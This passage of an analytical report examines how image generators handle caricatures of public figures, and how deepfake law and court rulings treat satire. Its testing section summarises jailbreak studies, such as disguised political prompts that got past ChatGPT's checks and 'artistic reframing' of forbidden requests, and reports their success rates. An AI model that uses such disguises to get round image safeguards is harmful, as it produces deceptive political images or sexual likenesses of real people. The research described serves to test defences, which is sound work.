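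The percentages are consistent with about 915 prompts in this category, which would mean 15 and 14 unsafe images for the two new versions and 19 for the old one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new versions and the old one. It also had a "Political" category, with lower rates of 0.35% and 0.71%. A compromising picture of a politician, such as the cartoon of the senator pocketing a bribe, could fall under either category, and OpenAI did not explain which one applies. It did not report separate results for cartoons in either category.

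OpenAI described "Other" as things that "should be protected against". Taken literally, that includes religious satire, so a blocked satirical cartoon would count as a success in the test. OpenAI designed all the prompts to break its rules, so the results do not measure how often the checks block caricatures that the rules allow.

### Studies of deliberate evasion

Academic researchers have reported much higher failure rates because they tried to get round the checks. For *PC2* (2026), Choi, Seo and colleagues at KAIST and other South Korean institutions wrote 240 prompts that put 36 public figures in politically inflammatory scenes, such as a leader holding an extremist flag. In November 2025 they tested the prompts on ChatGPT with three of its language models. ChatGPT blocked all 240 undisguised prompts. After the researchers disguised them, 86% succeeded with GPT-4o, 68% with GPT-5 and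 76% with GPT-5.1.

Human annotators counted a picture as a success if it kept the controversial content and the intended person was recognisable. The checks' general weakness was that they depended heavily on how a request was worded, and they often missed the link between a person and a controversial symbol or slogan when the wording was indirect. ChatGPT had blocked every plainly worded version, so this looks like a gap in enforcement.

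The study's examples all ask for a "realistic image", so its success rates might not carry over to stylised figures. ChatGPT might refuse fewer requests for a felt puppet holding the flag, or it might make the puppet too crude for annotators to recognise the person.

Choi and colleagues also gave 207 of the pictures to LlavaGuard, an open-source filter that can reason about images. It flagged 33 of them, and 99 after the researchers added instructions about political content. It missed the rest partly because it often described heads of state only as "a man in a suit". A filter that often fails to identify heads of state in realistic pictures is unlikely to do better with toy or caricature versions of them.

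The researchers proposed combining the improved filter with an extra check on the prompt. This cut the share of successful attempts on GPT-4o from 86% to just under 12%. A stricter defence in an earlier version of the study stopped every attempt, according to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*. But it also rejected ordinary political requests, and in some cases every harmless prompt the researchers tried.

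Midjourney did not support 17 of the 36 public figures, and Nano Banana did not support 14. Nano Banana Pro supported all 36 and produced the requested picture for 77% of the undisguised prompts, which fits NewsGuard's results.

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (April 2026) studied whether safety checks are more lenient when a request looks like art. They tested five ways of disguising a forbidden request on Gemini, Sora, Grok and the Chinese model Qwen, with 150 attempts for each. "Artistic reframing", which presents a forbidden picture as a work of art, succeeded in 60% to 69% of attempts. A different disguise had the highest success rate, about 74%.

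This study does not test stylised public figures either. It is mainly about nudity and violence, and a picture that borrows the theme of a famous painting can still look like a photograph. One example leaves a blank for a person's name, but the study gives no separate results for public figures. Mustafa and colleagues also did not report how often the four systems accepted the same requests without the artistic framing, so it is unclear how much the framing helped. The successful requests are enforcement gaps where the companies forbid the resulting images.

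People who run an open model on their own computers may not face any checks. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models, which produced the risky content for 83% to 97% of the prompts about political figures. The rates for prompts in general are probably lower, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already produced risky content on at least one of two models, both of which were among the eight. The study did not vary style, and it does not show either kind of gap because no provider was applying a rule.

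Zhang and colleagues also tested ways of altering a model to stop it from producing certain content. One of them, SPEED, reduced the rate for political figures in an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 91% to 20%. A model that can no longer draw a president might also be unable to caricature him. The method would then work in every style, but it would also prevent harmless satire.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for image filters that varies the written policy instead of the picture's style. Its policies on celebrity likenesses include one for a "Parody Friendly" creative assistant and one for a stock-photo service. A filter has to apply the policy it is given, since blocking every celebrity it recognises would be a mistake under some policies.

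The table lists the main tests by whether they varied style and what kind of gap they found.

| Test | When | Requests | Style varied? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media, ChatGPT | Spring 2025 | 5 about Trump | Yes, but not with matched prompts | Possible enforcement gap, after a probable over-refusal |
| The Verge, Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | Two scenes quoted | Yes, but without naming a public figure | None for the cartoons |
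| Tow Center in CJR, six generators | October 2025 | 15 people per generator | No | Neither |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson, Nano Banana Pro | Late 2025 | 30, of which 9 involved public figures | No | Coverage for likenesses, enforcement for false claims |
| Hoag and colleagues, 14 models | March 2026 | 1,809 per model, of which 414 were about celebrities | Only in the pictures used to choose a detector | Neither |
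| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | Published April 2026 | 3,112 images in instant mode, 6,944 in thinking mode | No results by style | Enforcement |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5, "Other" category | Published September 2026 | About 915 (estimated) | No results by style | Enforcement |
| Choi and colleagues, ChatGPT | November 2025 | 240 | No | Enforcement |
| Mustafa and colleagues, four systems | Published April 2026 | 150 per kind of disguise | Artistic framing, without matched prompts | Enforcement, mainly for nudity and violence |
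| Zhang and colleagues, eight open models | Published 2025 | 6,432 on all subjects | No | Neither |

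## Satire, parody and the legal definition of a deepfake

Providers that want to allow parody have to define it, and so do legislatures that write deepfake laws. Some of these laws exempt cartoons because of how they look, while others exempt satire because of its purpose, so the same picture can be exempt under one law but not another.

### Satire, parody and caricature

A caricature exaggerates someone's features but need not criticise them. A street artist might draw the senator with enormous glasses, and she might like the portrait enough to hang it in her office. Satire uses ridicule to criticise a person, an institution or a practice. The bribe cartoon is satire if the artist is attacking the senator's vote for a donor's bill. Parody is a humorous imitation of a recognisable person or work, such as a mock campaign advertisement in which someone with the senator's accent reads out a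 price list for her votes.

One picture can be satire, parody and a deepfake at once. The Court of Justice of the European Union defined parody in *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), a copyright case about a calendar that a Flemish nationalist politician had handed out. The calendar's cover imitated that of a 1961 comic book, on which a man in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. In the new version the man was the mayor of Ghent, and the people gathering the coins wore veils or had dark skin. The court set two conditions, neither of which depends on whether the work is drawn: a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and it must express humour or mockery.

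Satire can look entirely realistic, as Trump's video of himself in a fighter jet did. It can also work without pictures. The fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about an article from the satirical website The Babylon Bee, headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg", before concluding that it had no basis in fact. A caricature doesn't have to be a drawing, since Benson and Perrett made theirs by distorting photographs.

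A cartoon style does not make a picture satire. A toy-brick image of a prime minister signing papers at his desk contains no criticism, and on a cereal box it would be advertising. Laura Loomer took a toy-brick video captioned "Who's next?" as a death threat.

### Laws that cover only realistic imitations

The European Union's AI Act defines a deep fake in Article 3(60) as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear ...". Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial, but a private person who makes a picture for fun does not have to. The duty became enforceable on August 2, 2026, the date given in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Article 50 Compliance Before August 2*.

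The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026. They do not bind the courts, but regulators are likely to follow them. Under the guidelines, a senator depicted as a toy-brick figure or an ink drawing seems to fall outside the definition of a deepfake for two reasons. The Commission interprets "persons" as realistic human beings. It also excludes scenes that defy nature and could mislead nobody, such as elephants driving cars, and a toy president that walks and talks is a similar case.

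The European Commission's list of things that are not deep fakes includes an "AI-generated cartoon of a pre-existing image depicting a historical event". This is an easy case because the event happened. The bribe cartoon depicts an event that did not happen, which could matter because the Commission distinguishes "authentic" from "truthful". Authenticity concerns where a picture came from and how it was made, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct. The bribe cartoon is obviously not an authentic recording, but on the bare words of the Act, it might falsely appear truthful to a voter who believed its accusation. The requirement of realistic persons probably still excludes it, though none of the Commission's examples is a cartoon containing a false accusation.

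The Commission treats a picture as a deep fake if it could mislead part of the audience that the publisher can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI, whether or not the publisher meant to deceive them. A fairly lifelike animated senator could therefore be a deep fake on a website for children but not on one for professional animators. The Commission accepts that a photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deep fake, but says that "photorealism alone is not determinative".

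A cartoon can still fall within the definition because of its sound. The guidelines treat a cloned voice of a podcast's regular presenter as a deep fake, but not an artificial voice for a fictional character when nobody is deceived about who is speaking. If a felt puppet of the senator speaks in a convincing clone of her voice, the voice probably meets the definition even if the puppet does not.

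Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists Article 50's duty on companies that make image generators separately from its duty on users. Under Article 50(2), these companies must mark AI-made content so that software can detect it, whether or not the content is realistic. The duty also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The guidelines excuse "standard editing", but not edits that materially change a picture's style, so turning a press photograph into a cartoon would normally require a mark. In Europe, the bribe cartoon therefore probably needs a hidden mark from the provider but no visible label from the person who publishes it.

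In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has a stricter test of realism. The Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* notes that it also requires platforms to have a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's report. The crime covers AI-made pictures if they are "digital forgeries", meaning intimate depictions that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

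An explicit drawing of the senator, however humiliating, is not a digital forgery, because anyone can distinguish it from a photograph. Congress could have left the test of realism out of the definition. Its 2003 law on obscene depictions of children expressly includes "a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting". For adults, Congress left explicit cartoons to other laws and to the companies' own rules, some of which cover drawn likenesses.

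The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The version introduced in April 2025 defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a particular person. A good caricature is identifiable but not highly realistic, so it falls outside the definition. The bill's exclusion for satire and parody therefore matters mainly for lifelike imitations. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

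### Exemptions for satire

An exemption for satire depends on whether a work functions as satire, not on how realistic it looks, so it can cover a lifelike video and exclude a toy-style depiction.

The AI Act partly exempts deep fakes from its disclosure rule when they belong to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work. The publisher must still disclose that the deep fake is artificial, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission describes satirical works as ones intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. One of its examples is an altered image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policy decisions.

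The Commission interprets the word "evidently" strictly, so a publisher whose joke might puzzle the audience has to use the ordinary label. Exaggeration, irony and publication somewhere that people associate with comedy all count in favour of the lighter rule. If a work is both informative and creative, the informative side prevails. An animated news bulletin with a lifelike senator in it might therefore need the ordinary label even if it is funny. Explosive Media's videos are unlikely to count as deep fakes because of their toy-brick style. If they did, they would be hard to classify on this test, because they are plainly comic but some viewers treated them as news.

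The lighter label also does not exempt satirists from other laws. Under the guidelines, they must still respect data protection, intellectual property and people's rights over their own image and voice. National law on insult and defamation continues to apply.

Denmark is considering a law that combines both methods. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, proposed it after somebody turned her picture into a video without her consent. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) describes the proposal as a ban on sharing "lifelike representations of a person" without permission. Under an earlier draft, the protection would last for 50 years after a person's death, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

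That draft also exempted imitations that are mainly "caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism", according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service. But the exemption would not apply if the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or "essential interests". The bill of October 2026 has a similar limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

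An article on the legal news site Mondaq noted that Denmark's culture ministry thought the ban on lifelike imitations could still cover caricatures, depending on their content and context. The ministry presumably had in mind realistic videos that exaggerate somebody's manner, since an ink drawing would not be lifelike.

The Danish government had expected the law to take effect on July 1, 2026, but Stampe did not introduce the bill until October 8. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that she hoped it would take effect at New Year. It still needed parliament's approval.

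The table compares how these texts would probably treat the bribe cartoon and a lifelike satirical video of the same scene.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | The bribe cartoon | A lifelike satirical video of the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | In force | No visible label | A discreet label if the satire is evident, otherwise an ordinary one |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Not covered | Not covered, because it is not intimate |
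| US NO FAKES bill | Not law | Not covered | Covered, unless the exclusion for satire applies |
| Danish bill | Not in force | Apparently not covered | Allowed, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |

None of these texts would stop the senator from suing over the cartoon for defamation. For that, older case law matters more.

### Cartoons and parodies in court

The leading American case concerned a parody advertisement that used a photograph rather than a cartoon. In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* parodied a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking it. The page showed a photograph of Jerry Falwell, a well-known Baptist minister, with an invented interview in which he described his first time as drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. It included a small-print notice at the bottom not to take it seriously.

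A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the page as describing real events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. The justices worried that a test of "outrageousness" would let jurors punish a speaker because they disliked his views. They pointed to the history of American political cartoons, which have often been cruel and unfair.

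This reasoning protects a caricature that only insults, but protection for the bribe cartoon is less certain because it could imply a factual claim. If readers would take the envelope as a metaphor for campaign donations, *Hustler* should protect the artist. If they would think the senator had taken cash, she could sue, but she would have to prove that the artist knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

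Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had decided a comparable case differently a year earlier. The magazine *konkret* had published cartoons by Rainer Hachfeld that showed Franz Josef Strauß, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with pigs in judges' robes. Hachfeld's point was that Strauß exploited a compliant judiciary and took an animal pleasure in it. German courts convicted Hachfeld of criminal insult, and he argued that the conviction violated his artistic freedom.

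The Constitutional Court agreed in 1987 that the drawings were art and that caricature works by exaggeration. It followed an established method of judging a satire's message separately from the "clothing" in which the artist presents it. The judges objected to the clothing because they thought Hachfeld had gone beyond exaggerating Strauß's features or criticising his politics, and had used sexual behaviour to strip him of his human dignity. German constitutional law treats human dignity as inviolable, so the court did not weigh it against artistic freedom. Hachfeld lost even though nobody could have believed that Strauß had done what the drawings showed.

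In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered Otto Mühl's painting *Apocalypse*, which showed public figures including Mother Teresa and the politician Jörg Haider in sexual positions. Mühl had painted the naked bodies and added faces from newspaper photographs, some with black bars over the eyes. After a Vienna gallery exhibited the painting in 1998, Walter Meischberger, a former general secretary of Haider's party who was also depicted, sued. The Austrian courts banned the artists' association that ran the gallery from exhibiting the painting again.

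The European court ruled for the association by four votes to three. The majority considered the painting a caricature with satirical elements that was obviously not meant to show reality. It wrote that satire, through exaggeration and distortion, "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". It also relied on facts unrelated to the painting's style: Meischberger was one of the less famous people in it, an angry visitor had already covered his figure with red paint, and the Austrian ban was not limited in time or place. Dissenting judges thought the painting violated human dignity, the ground on which Hachfeld had lost.

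In *Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Portugal had violated a local politician's freedom of expression by convicting him of aggravated defamation for posting three cartoons by an artist on his blog. The cartoons depicted a female municipal councillor as a scantily dressed sow, next to a donkey representing the mayor. The Portuguese courts had convicted him partly because they thought the drawings attacked her honour as a woman. The European Court found that they had paid too little attention to the political debate around the cartoons and to the exaggeration that people expect of satire, and that such convictions could discourage others from satirising politicians.

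These cases are hard to reconcile. The sow in stockings is less explicit than Hachfeld's pigs, but Mühl's painting is at least as explicit. The rulings differ partly because the German court treated dignity as an absolute limit, while the European court weighed reputation against free expression in each case. A provider that applies one worldwide rule to animal caricatures will therefore probably be stricter than the law in some places and more lenient in others.

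Drawing style did matter in two Californian cases about the right of publicity, which Vanna White had relied on against Samsung's robot. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist had sold T-shirts with his skilful, accurate charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because he had added too little of his own to their likenesses. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over a comic featuring the villainous Autumn brothers, who had long white hair and were half human, half giant worm. The same court ruled for the publisher because it had turned the musicians into something new.

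A rule that covers only photorealistic pictures would have allowed Saderup's drawing, which was not a photograph. California's test depends instead on how much the artist transformed the person, so a plain toy-brick singer on a T-shirt could lose, while a photographic collage that turns the singer into something strange could win.

### California's election deepfake laws

*Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) brought AI into this line of cases. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, narrated by an AI copy of her voice that called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a history of the case by his lawyers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. On September 17 he signed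 two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

The first law, AB 2839, restricted election-related media that portrayed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It applied only to content that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Satirists could publish such content with a disclaimer that it had been manipulated.

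Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deceptive videos that harmed a candidate and ignored those that helped one. The law also let almost anyone who received a video sue over it, including people the video had not harmed. The judge thought California could have used narrower measures, such as a ban on false statements about when and where to vote.

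The judge struck down the California law even though it exempted satire that carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and the judge wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) quotes this remark in its headline. The ruling is also a warning for the drafters of the EU's AI Act, although the European rule allows a label that does not interfere with the work.

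California argued that the law did not affect satire, since satire does not pretend to be an authentic record. But the state had earlier said that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, and at the hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered it. The judge noted that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for genuine ones. He also considered the law unconstitutionally vague.

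AB 2839 would almost certainly not have covered a silent toy-brick depiction of Harris, because such a depiction could not appear to be an authentic record. The law might have covered one that used her cloned voice. The judge reasoned that content need appear authentic only in some respect, and that the plaintiffs' videos did so because they reproduced politicians' voices.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The same court held in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The court did not decide in this ruling whether the law violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs on AB 2655 by March 2026. The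 Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision from the appeals court.

### Judging a request before a picture exists

The judges in these cases could see the finished work and knew where it had appeared. *Hustler*'s readers had the small print, Mühl's painting hung in an art gallery, and the Portuguese cartoons belonged to a local dispute. When a generator receives a request for the senator as a sow, there is no picture, place of publication or audience yet. Of the factors that the European Commission lists for recognising evident satire, the generator can therefore check only the style, and only roughly until it has made the picture.

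The user could explain the joke in the prompt, but people can falsely claim that a request is satire. A provider that accepts such claims lets anyone use its satire exemption, but ignoring them would remove the exemption altogether. Details in the prompt may still help, since a request that names the vote the cartoon is about gives a model more to judge than one that says only "make her look disgusting". But cartoonists have never had to explain their jokes before drawing them, and many good cartoons come from short instructions.

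A picture's legal status can also change after the generator delivers it. Suppose a user generates a picture of a senator as a toy-brick figure with an envelope of cash. The picture is probably lawful comment on a satirical website under a headline about the donor's bill, but it could support a defamation claim if it appears in a leaflet that says the police are investigating her. The Danish limit on seriously dangerous misinformation would be just as hard to apply in advance, because the danger depends on who shares the picture and what they say about it.

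Legislatures have mostly avoided this problem by regulating publication. The Danish bill covers sharing, the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish intimate images or threaten to, and Article 50(4) of the AI Act leaves it to the person using the AI system to decide whether a work is evidently satirical. That person usually knows the joke and the audience. The AI Act also requires providers to mark files, but they can do this without judging whether the content is satirical.

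Safety models also have much less time than courts. Mühl's painting was on display in 1998, and the European court ruled on it in 2007, with three of the seven judges dissenting. A safety model has seconds to decide, usually without arguments from either side. It would be unreasonable to expect it to reproduce the outcome of a close case, but most requests are not close. A harmless toy figure and a sexual image of a real person are both easier to judge than the bribe cartoon.

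### Rules stricter than the law

A provider can argue that its rules need not match the law on satire. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, and nobody has a general right to make a newspaper print their cartoon. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expression protected by the First Amendment. It is unsettled whether that reasoning extends to an image generator's refusals, but American law does not currently require OpenAI or Google to caricature a senator.

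Providers also have practical reasons to be cautious. They are subject to the laws of Germany as well as California, cannot check the facts behind every accusation, and may face complaints when a user publishes something unlawful. A newspaper can have an editor and perhaps a lawyer review a risky cartoon, but a company that produces billions of pictures cannot review each one. A simple rule that blocks some lawful jokes is cheaper and more predictable than trying to tell satire from defamation.

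The objection is that such a rule removes satire that legislatures and courts have deliberately protected. Midjourney bans "inflammatory" images of public figures, but the European court considers provocation part of the nature of satire. If a state banned demeaning pictures but permitted flattering ones, the ban would look much like the viewpoint discrimination that Judge Mendez found in AB 2839. He also criticised that law for trying to "stifle speech before it occurs". A refusal to generate an image also prevents speech in advance, and unlike a court injunction it usually comes without reasons or an appeal. The public never sees the cartoon, so it cannot judge whether the company was right to stop it.

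When a generator refuses to depict a senator, people who cannot draw lose more than a skilled cartoonist, who can draw the senator by hand, but they can still switch to a more permissive generator or an open model. The loss would become serious if all the popular tools adopted the same restriction, or if politicians pressured companies to refuse pictures that the government could not ban.

The company's freedom to refuse is a good answer to a user who claims a legal right to the picture, but a weaker one to criticism of the rule itself. A strict rule is easiest to justify for sexual images of real people, because the injury hardly depends on a political message and refusing to make them does little harm to political debate. It is hardest to justify for something like the bribe cartoon, which exists to make an accusation and can be judged as fair comment or a lie only in the context where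 it is published.

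## How a rule for stylised depictions could be written

A provider may want to stop a sexual drawing of a senator without also stopping a joke about her voting record. Whether it can depends on how it writes its rule, and it has four main options. It can forbid all depictions of recognisable public figures, or only photorealistic ones. It can forbid the same harmful content in every style and add a stricter limit on realistic images that could deceive. Or it can let the people depicted decide. Companies often mix these options, but the errors each one causes are easier to see separately.

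### Forbidding every recognisable public figure

OpenAI took this approach with DALL·E 3. Its main advantage is that the provider never has to judge a joke. A safety model doesn't have to classify the envelope in the bribe cartoon as a metaphor or an accusation, because the rule bars any image of the senator. Users also gain nothing by asking for a toy version after the system refuses a photograph.

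The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Samsung's robot. It refused to limit the right of publicity to a fixed list of ways to evoke a celebrity, because a list of nine "merely challenges the clever advertising strategist to come up with the tenth". But it distinguished Samsung's advertisement for video recorders from parodies that only poke fun, calling this "the difference between fun and profit". The ruling therefore supports a rule that covers every style, but gives little support for banning jokes that aren't sold.

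The main objection to a total ban is that it removes nearly all political cartoons along with the few harmful ones. It also stops a teacher from making a cartoon of a president for a civics lesson. Strictly speaking, these refusals are not over-refusals, because the provider's own rule forbids the pictures, so a company that tested only whether its checks followed the rule would count every blocked cartoon as a success.

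A total ban is also hard to enforce on stylised figures. The checks have to recognise a politician from a printed smile and a red coat, and the less resemblance they require, the more invented characters they will block by mistake. Someone also has to decide who is famous enough to protect.

### Forbidding only photorealistic public figures

A provider that restricts only realistic pictures directly addresses the danger that a fake photograph, unlike a cartoon, can pass as evidence that something happened. The rule doesn't restrict cartoons, and software can apply it fairly consistently.

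The video platform TikTok used realism in a more limited way, to decide which AI videos needed a label. Goldman (2024) reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials* that creators had to label realistic AI content but not cartoon-style content. Cartoons still had to follow TikTok's other policies, including those on impersonation and misinformation.

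A rule that tests only for realism is both too narrow and too broad. It does not cover a felt-puppet president who announces the wrong voting date, even though that could keep people from voting. It also blocks a lifelike picture of the president riding a dragon, which could hardly deceive anyone.

Toys cause a further problem because an AI picture of a plastic bobblehead on a desk might easily pass for a photograph of a real bobblehead. Google Cloud's filter uses the phrase "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity", which could describe either the picture as a whole or only the person in it. A provider could avoid this ambiguity by asking whether the image looks like a photograph of the actual person, not just of a real scene.

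### Limiting harmful content in every style

A provider can base its rule on the harms it wants to prevent. The rule might forbid threats, sexual images, false endorsements and false voting dates, whether the figure is a puppet or looks real. It would then add a stricter limit for realistic images, because a fake photograph of a president collapsing can cause a panic that a drawing of the same scene would not.

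The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, argued for something similar in 2024. A Facebook user had posted an altered seven-second clip of Joe Biden giving his adult granddaughter an "I Voted" sticker. The clip repeated the moment his hand touched her chest, and the caption called him a paedophile. Meta left the post up because its policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had not said. The board agreed that the policy did not apply, but called it incoherent and criticised Meta for focusing on how people made content rather than on the harms Meta wanted to prevent.

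The board was comparing AI with ordinary editing, so applying its argument to cartoons is an inference. It also treated appearance as relevant, noting that the obvious loop was unlikely to mislead the average user. If altered media broke no other rule, the board preferred labelling it to removing it. An image generator could similarly put a visible mark on a lifelike but harmless picture of a president instead of refusing to make it.

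TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), an older version of its rules, is a fairly complete example of this approach. Creators had to disclose realistic AI scenes. They could not use AI likenesses of children or private adults, but they could depict public figures as long as the video was not an endorsement and broke no other policy, such as those on hate speech, sexual exploitation and serious harassment. TikTok's examples of acceptable videos were a celebrity doing a popular dance and a historical figure in a history lesson. A separate rule banned misinformation about how, when and where to vote, and would have covered the puppet president.

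ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, later captured a much shorter wording of TikTok's rule. TikTok still required labels on realistic depictions, and it banned AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals". The ban on harming individuals illustrates the main objection to rules about harm. A fair caricature that makes a senator lose votes has harmed her in one sense, so the rule could forbid effective satire unless the provider defines harm more narrowly.

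A generator also has less information than TikTok, which can see the finished video, the caption and the account that posted it. It will therefore refuse some allowed requests and accept some prohibited ones. OpenAI found the same trade-off in automated tests of its 4o image generator as with human red teamers. Refusals by the chat model made the output only slightly safer but lowered the score for accepting allowed requests from 0.899 to 0.830. These results cover all subjects, so the effect on political cartoons could be larger or smaller.

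### OpenAI's opt-out list

When OpenAI dropped its ban on public figures in March 2025, it applied the safeguards it already used for edits of realistic photographs of people and let public figures opt out. It said this approach was more precise than the total block in DALL·E and could allow "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". Stylised depictions suit all four purposes. For example, a history teacher may want a cartoon of a past president, or a satirist may want a caricature of the current one.

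OpenAI's Joanne Jang wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that public figures are difficult because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can overlap. OpenAI wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status. Its staff did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so they created a list that would let people decide for themselves.

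Jang also argued that AI companies' employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create. After launches, users regularly found good uses that employees had not imagined. Employees sometimes asked whether better memes were worth the risk that someone would use them to hurt people, but she objected that this question set small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. She quoted her colleague Jason Kwon as saying that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything" but that this is not what models are for.

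This is a strong argument against a secret list of protected celebrities. A total ban enforced by a blocklist protects only the people whose names the staff thought to add. But an opt-out list still requires judgement, because someone has to confirm that a request comes from the senator and decide whether her party or her former manager may make it for her. OpenAI's descriptions of the list also differed. Jang offered it to "anyone who can be depicted by our models", while the system card and OpenAI's guidance of July 2025, which linked to a form, mentioned only public figures. One reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people.

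OpenAI remained stricter about realistic pictures. It wrote in its April 2026 system card for Images 2.0 that convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones, violate its policies. The company therefore combines all the options except a total ban. Its current usage policies do not mention the opt-out list.

### The burden of opting out

Under an opt-out rule, a company treats silence as permission, so the person depicted has to make the effort to object. A senator must first learn that a generator can depict her, then find the right form, and then do the same for every other company that has a generator.

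Some early reactions to OpenAI's list focused on whether people would use it. Willison wondered whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. About two weeks after the launch, a commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against using the list or not to know about it. A company cannot easily tell a politician who has considered the matter and welcomes cartoons from one who has never heard of the form. The technology site BGR complained more broadly that OpenAI was making deepfakes too easy to create.

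SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, rejects opt-out in principle. TheWrap quoted its leaders as saying that "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent". One of them, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to MPR News (2025). Rosenberg similarly argues in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that, with Sora, OpenAI left individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse it could have prevented.

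Meta's short-lived tagging feature provoked the same dispute in July 2026. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Axios that people should not wake up to find their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA insisted on "a clear and conspicuous opt-in". Meta said it had meant to give people control, but admitted the feature had "missed the mark".

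These criticisms are strongest for private people and for actors, who earn their living partly from their faces. Meta's feature drew on the Instagram accounts of ordinary adults, many of whom had no reason to expect strangers to depict them. A president has staff who can fill in forms, and can expect to be caricatured.

With politicians, the more serious problem may be that an opt-out can block satire. OpenAI offered public figures a way to stop their "depiction", without limiting this to realistic pictures. Read literally, that offer would let a president block every caricature of himself, including the satire that OpenAI gave as a reason for the change. The politicians most likely to opt out are probably those satirists most want to draw. A provider could reduce this problem by letting elected officials opt out of realistic images and advertising but not of political cartoons.

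### Asking for consent first

Under an opt-in rule, the person who wants the picture must get permission. Sora's cameo feature worked this way, and OpenAI let people withdraw their permission at any time and see every video that included their likeness, even other users' drafts. They could also turn on stricter settings that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul let the public use his likeness, and Rosenberg reported that this brought more than one billion views in six days. Paul jokingly threatened to sue over the absurd videos.

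A consent requirement works well for an entertainer who wants the attention, but it would end most hostile satire. Few politicians would approve the bribe cartoon, and even a politician who agreed to a caricature might insist on changes.

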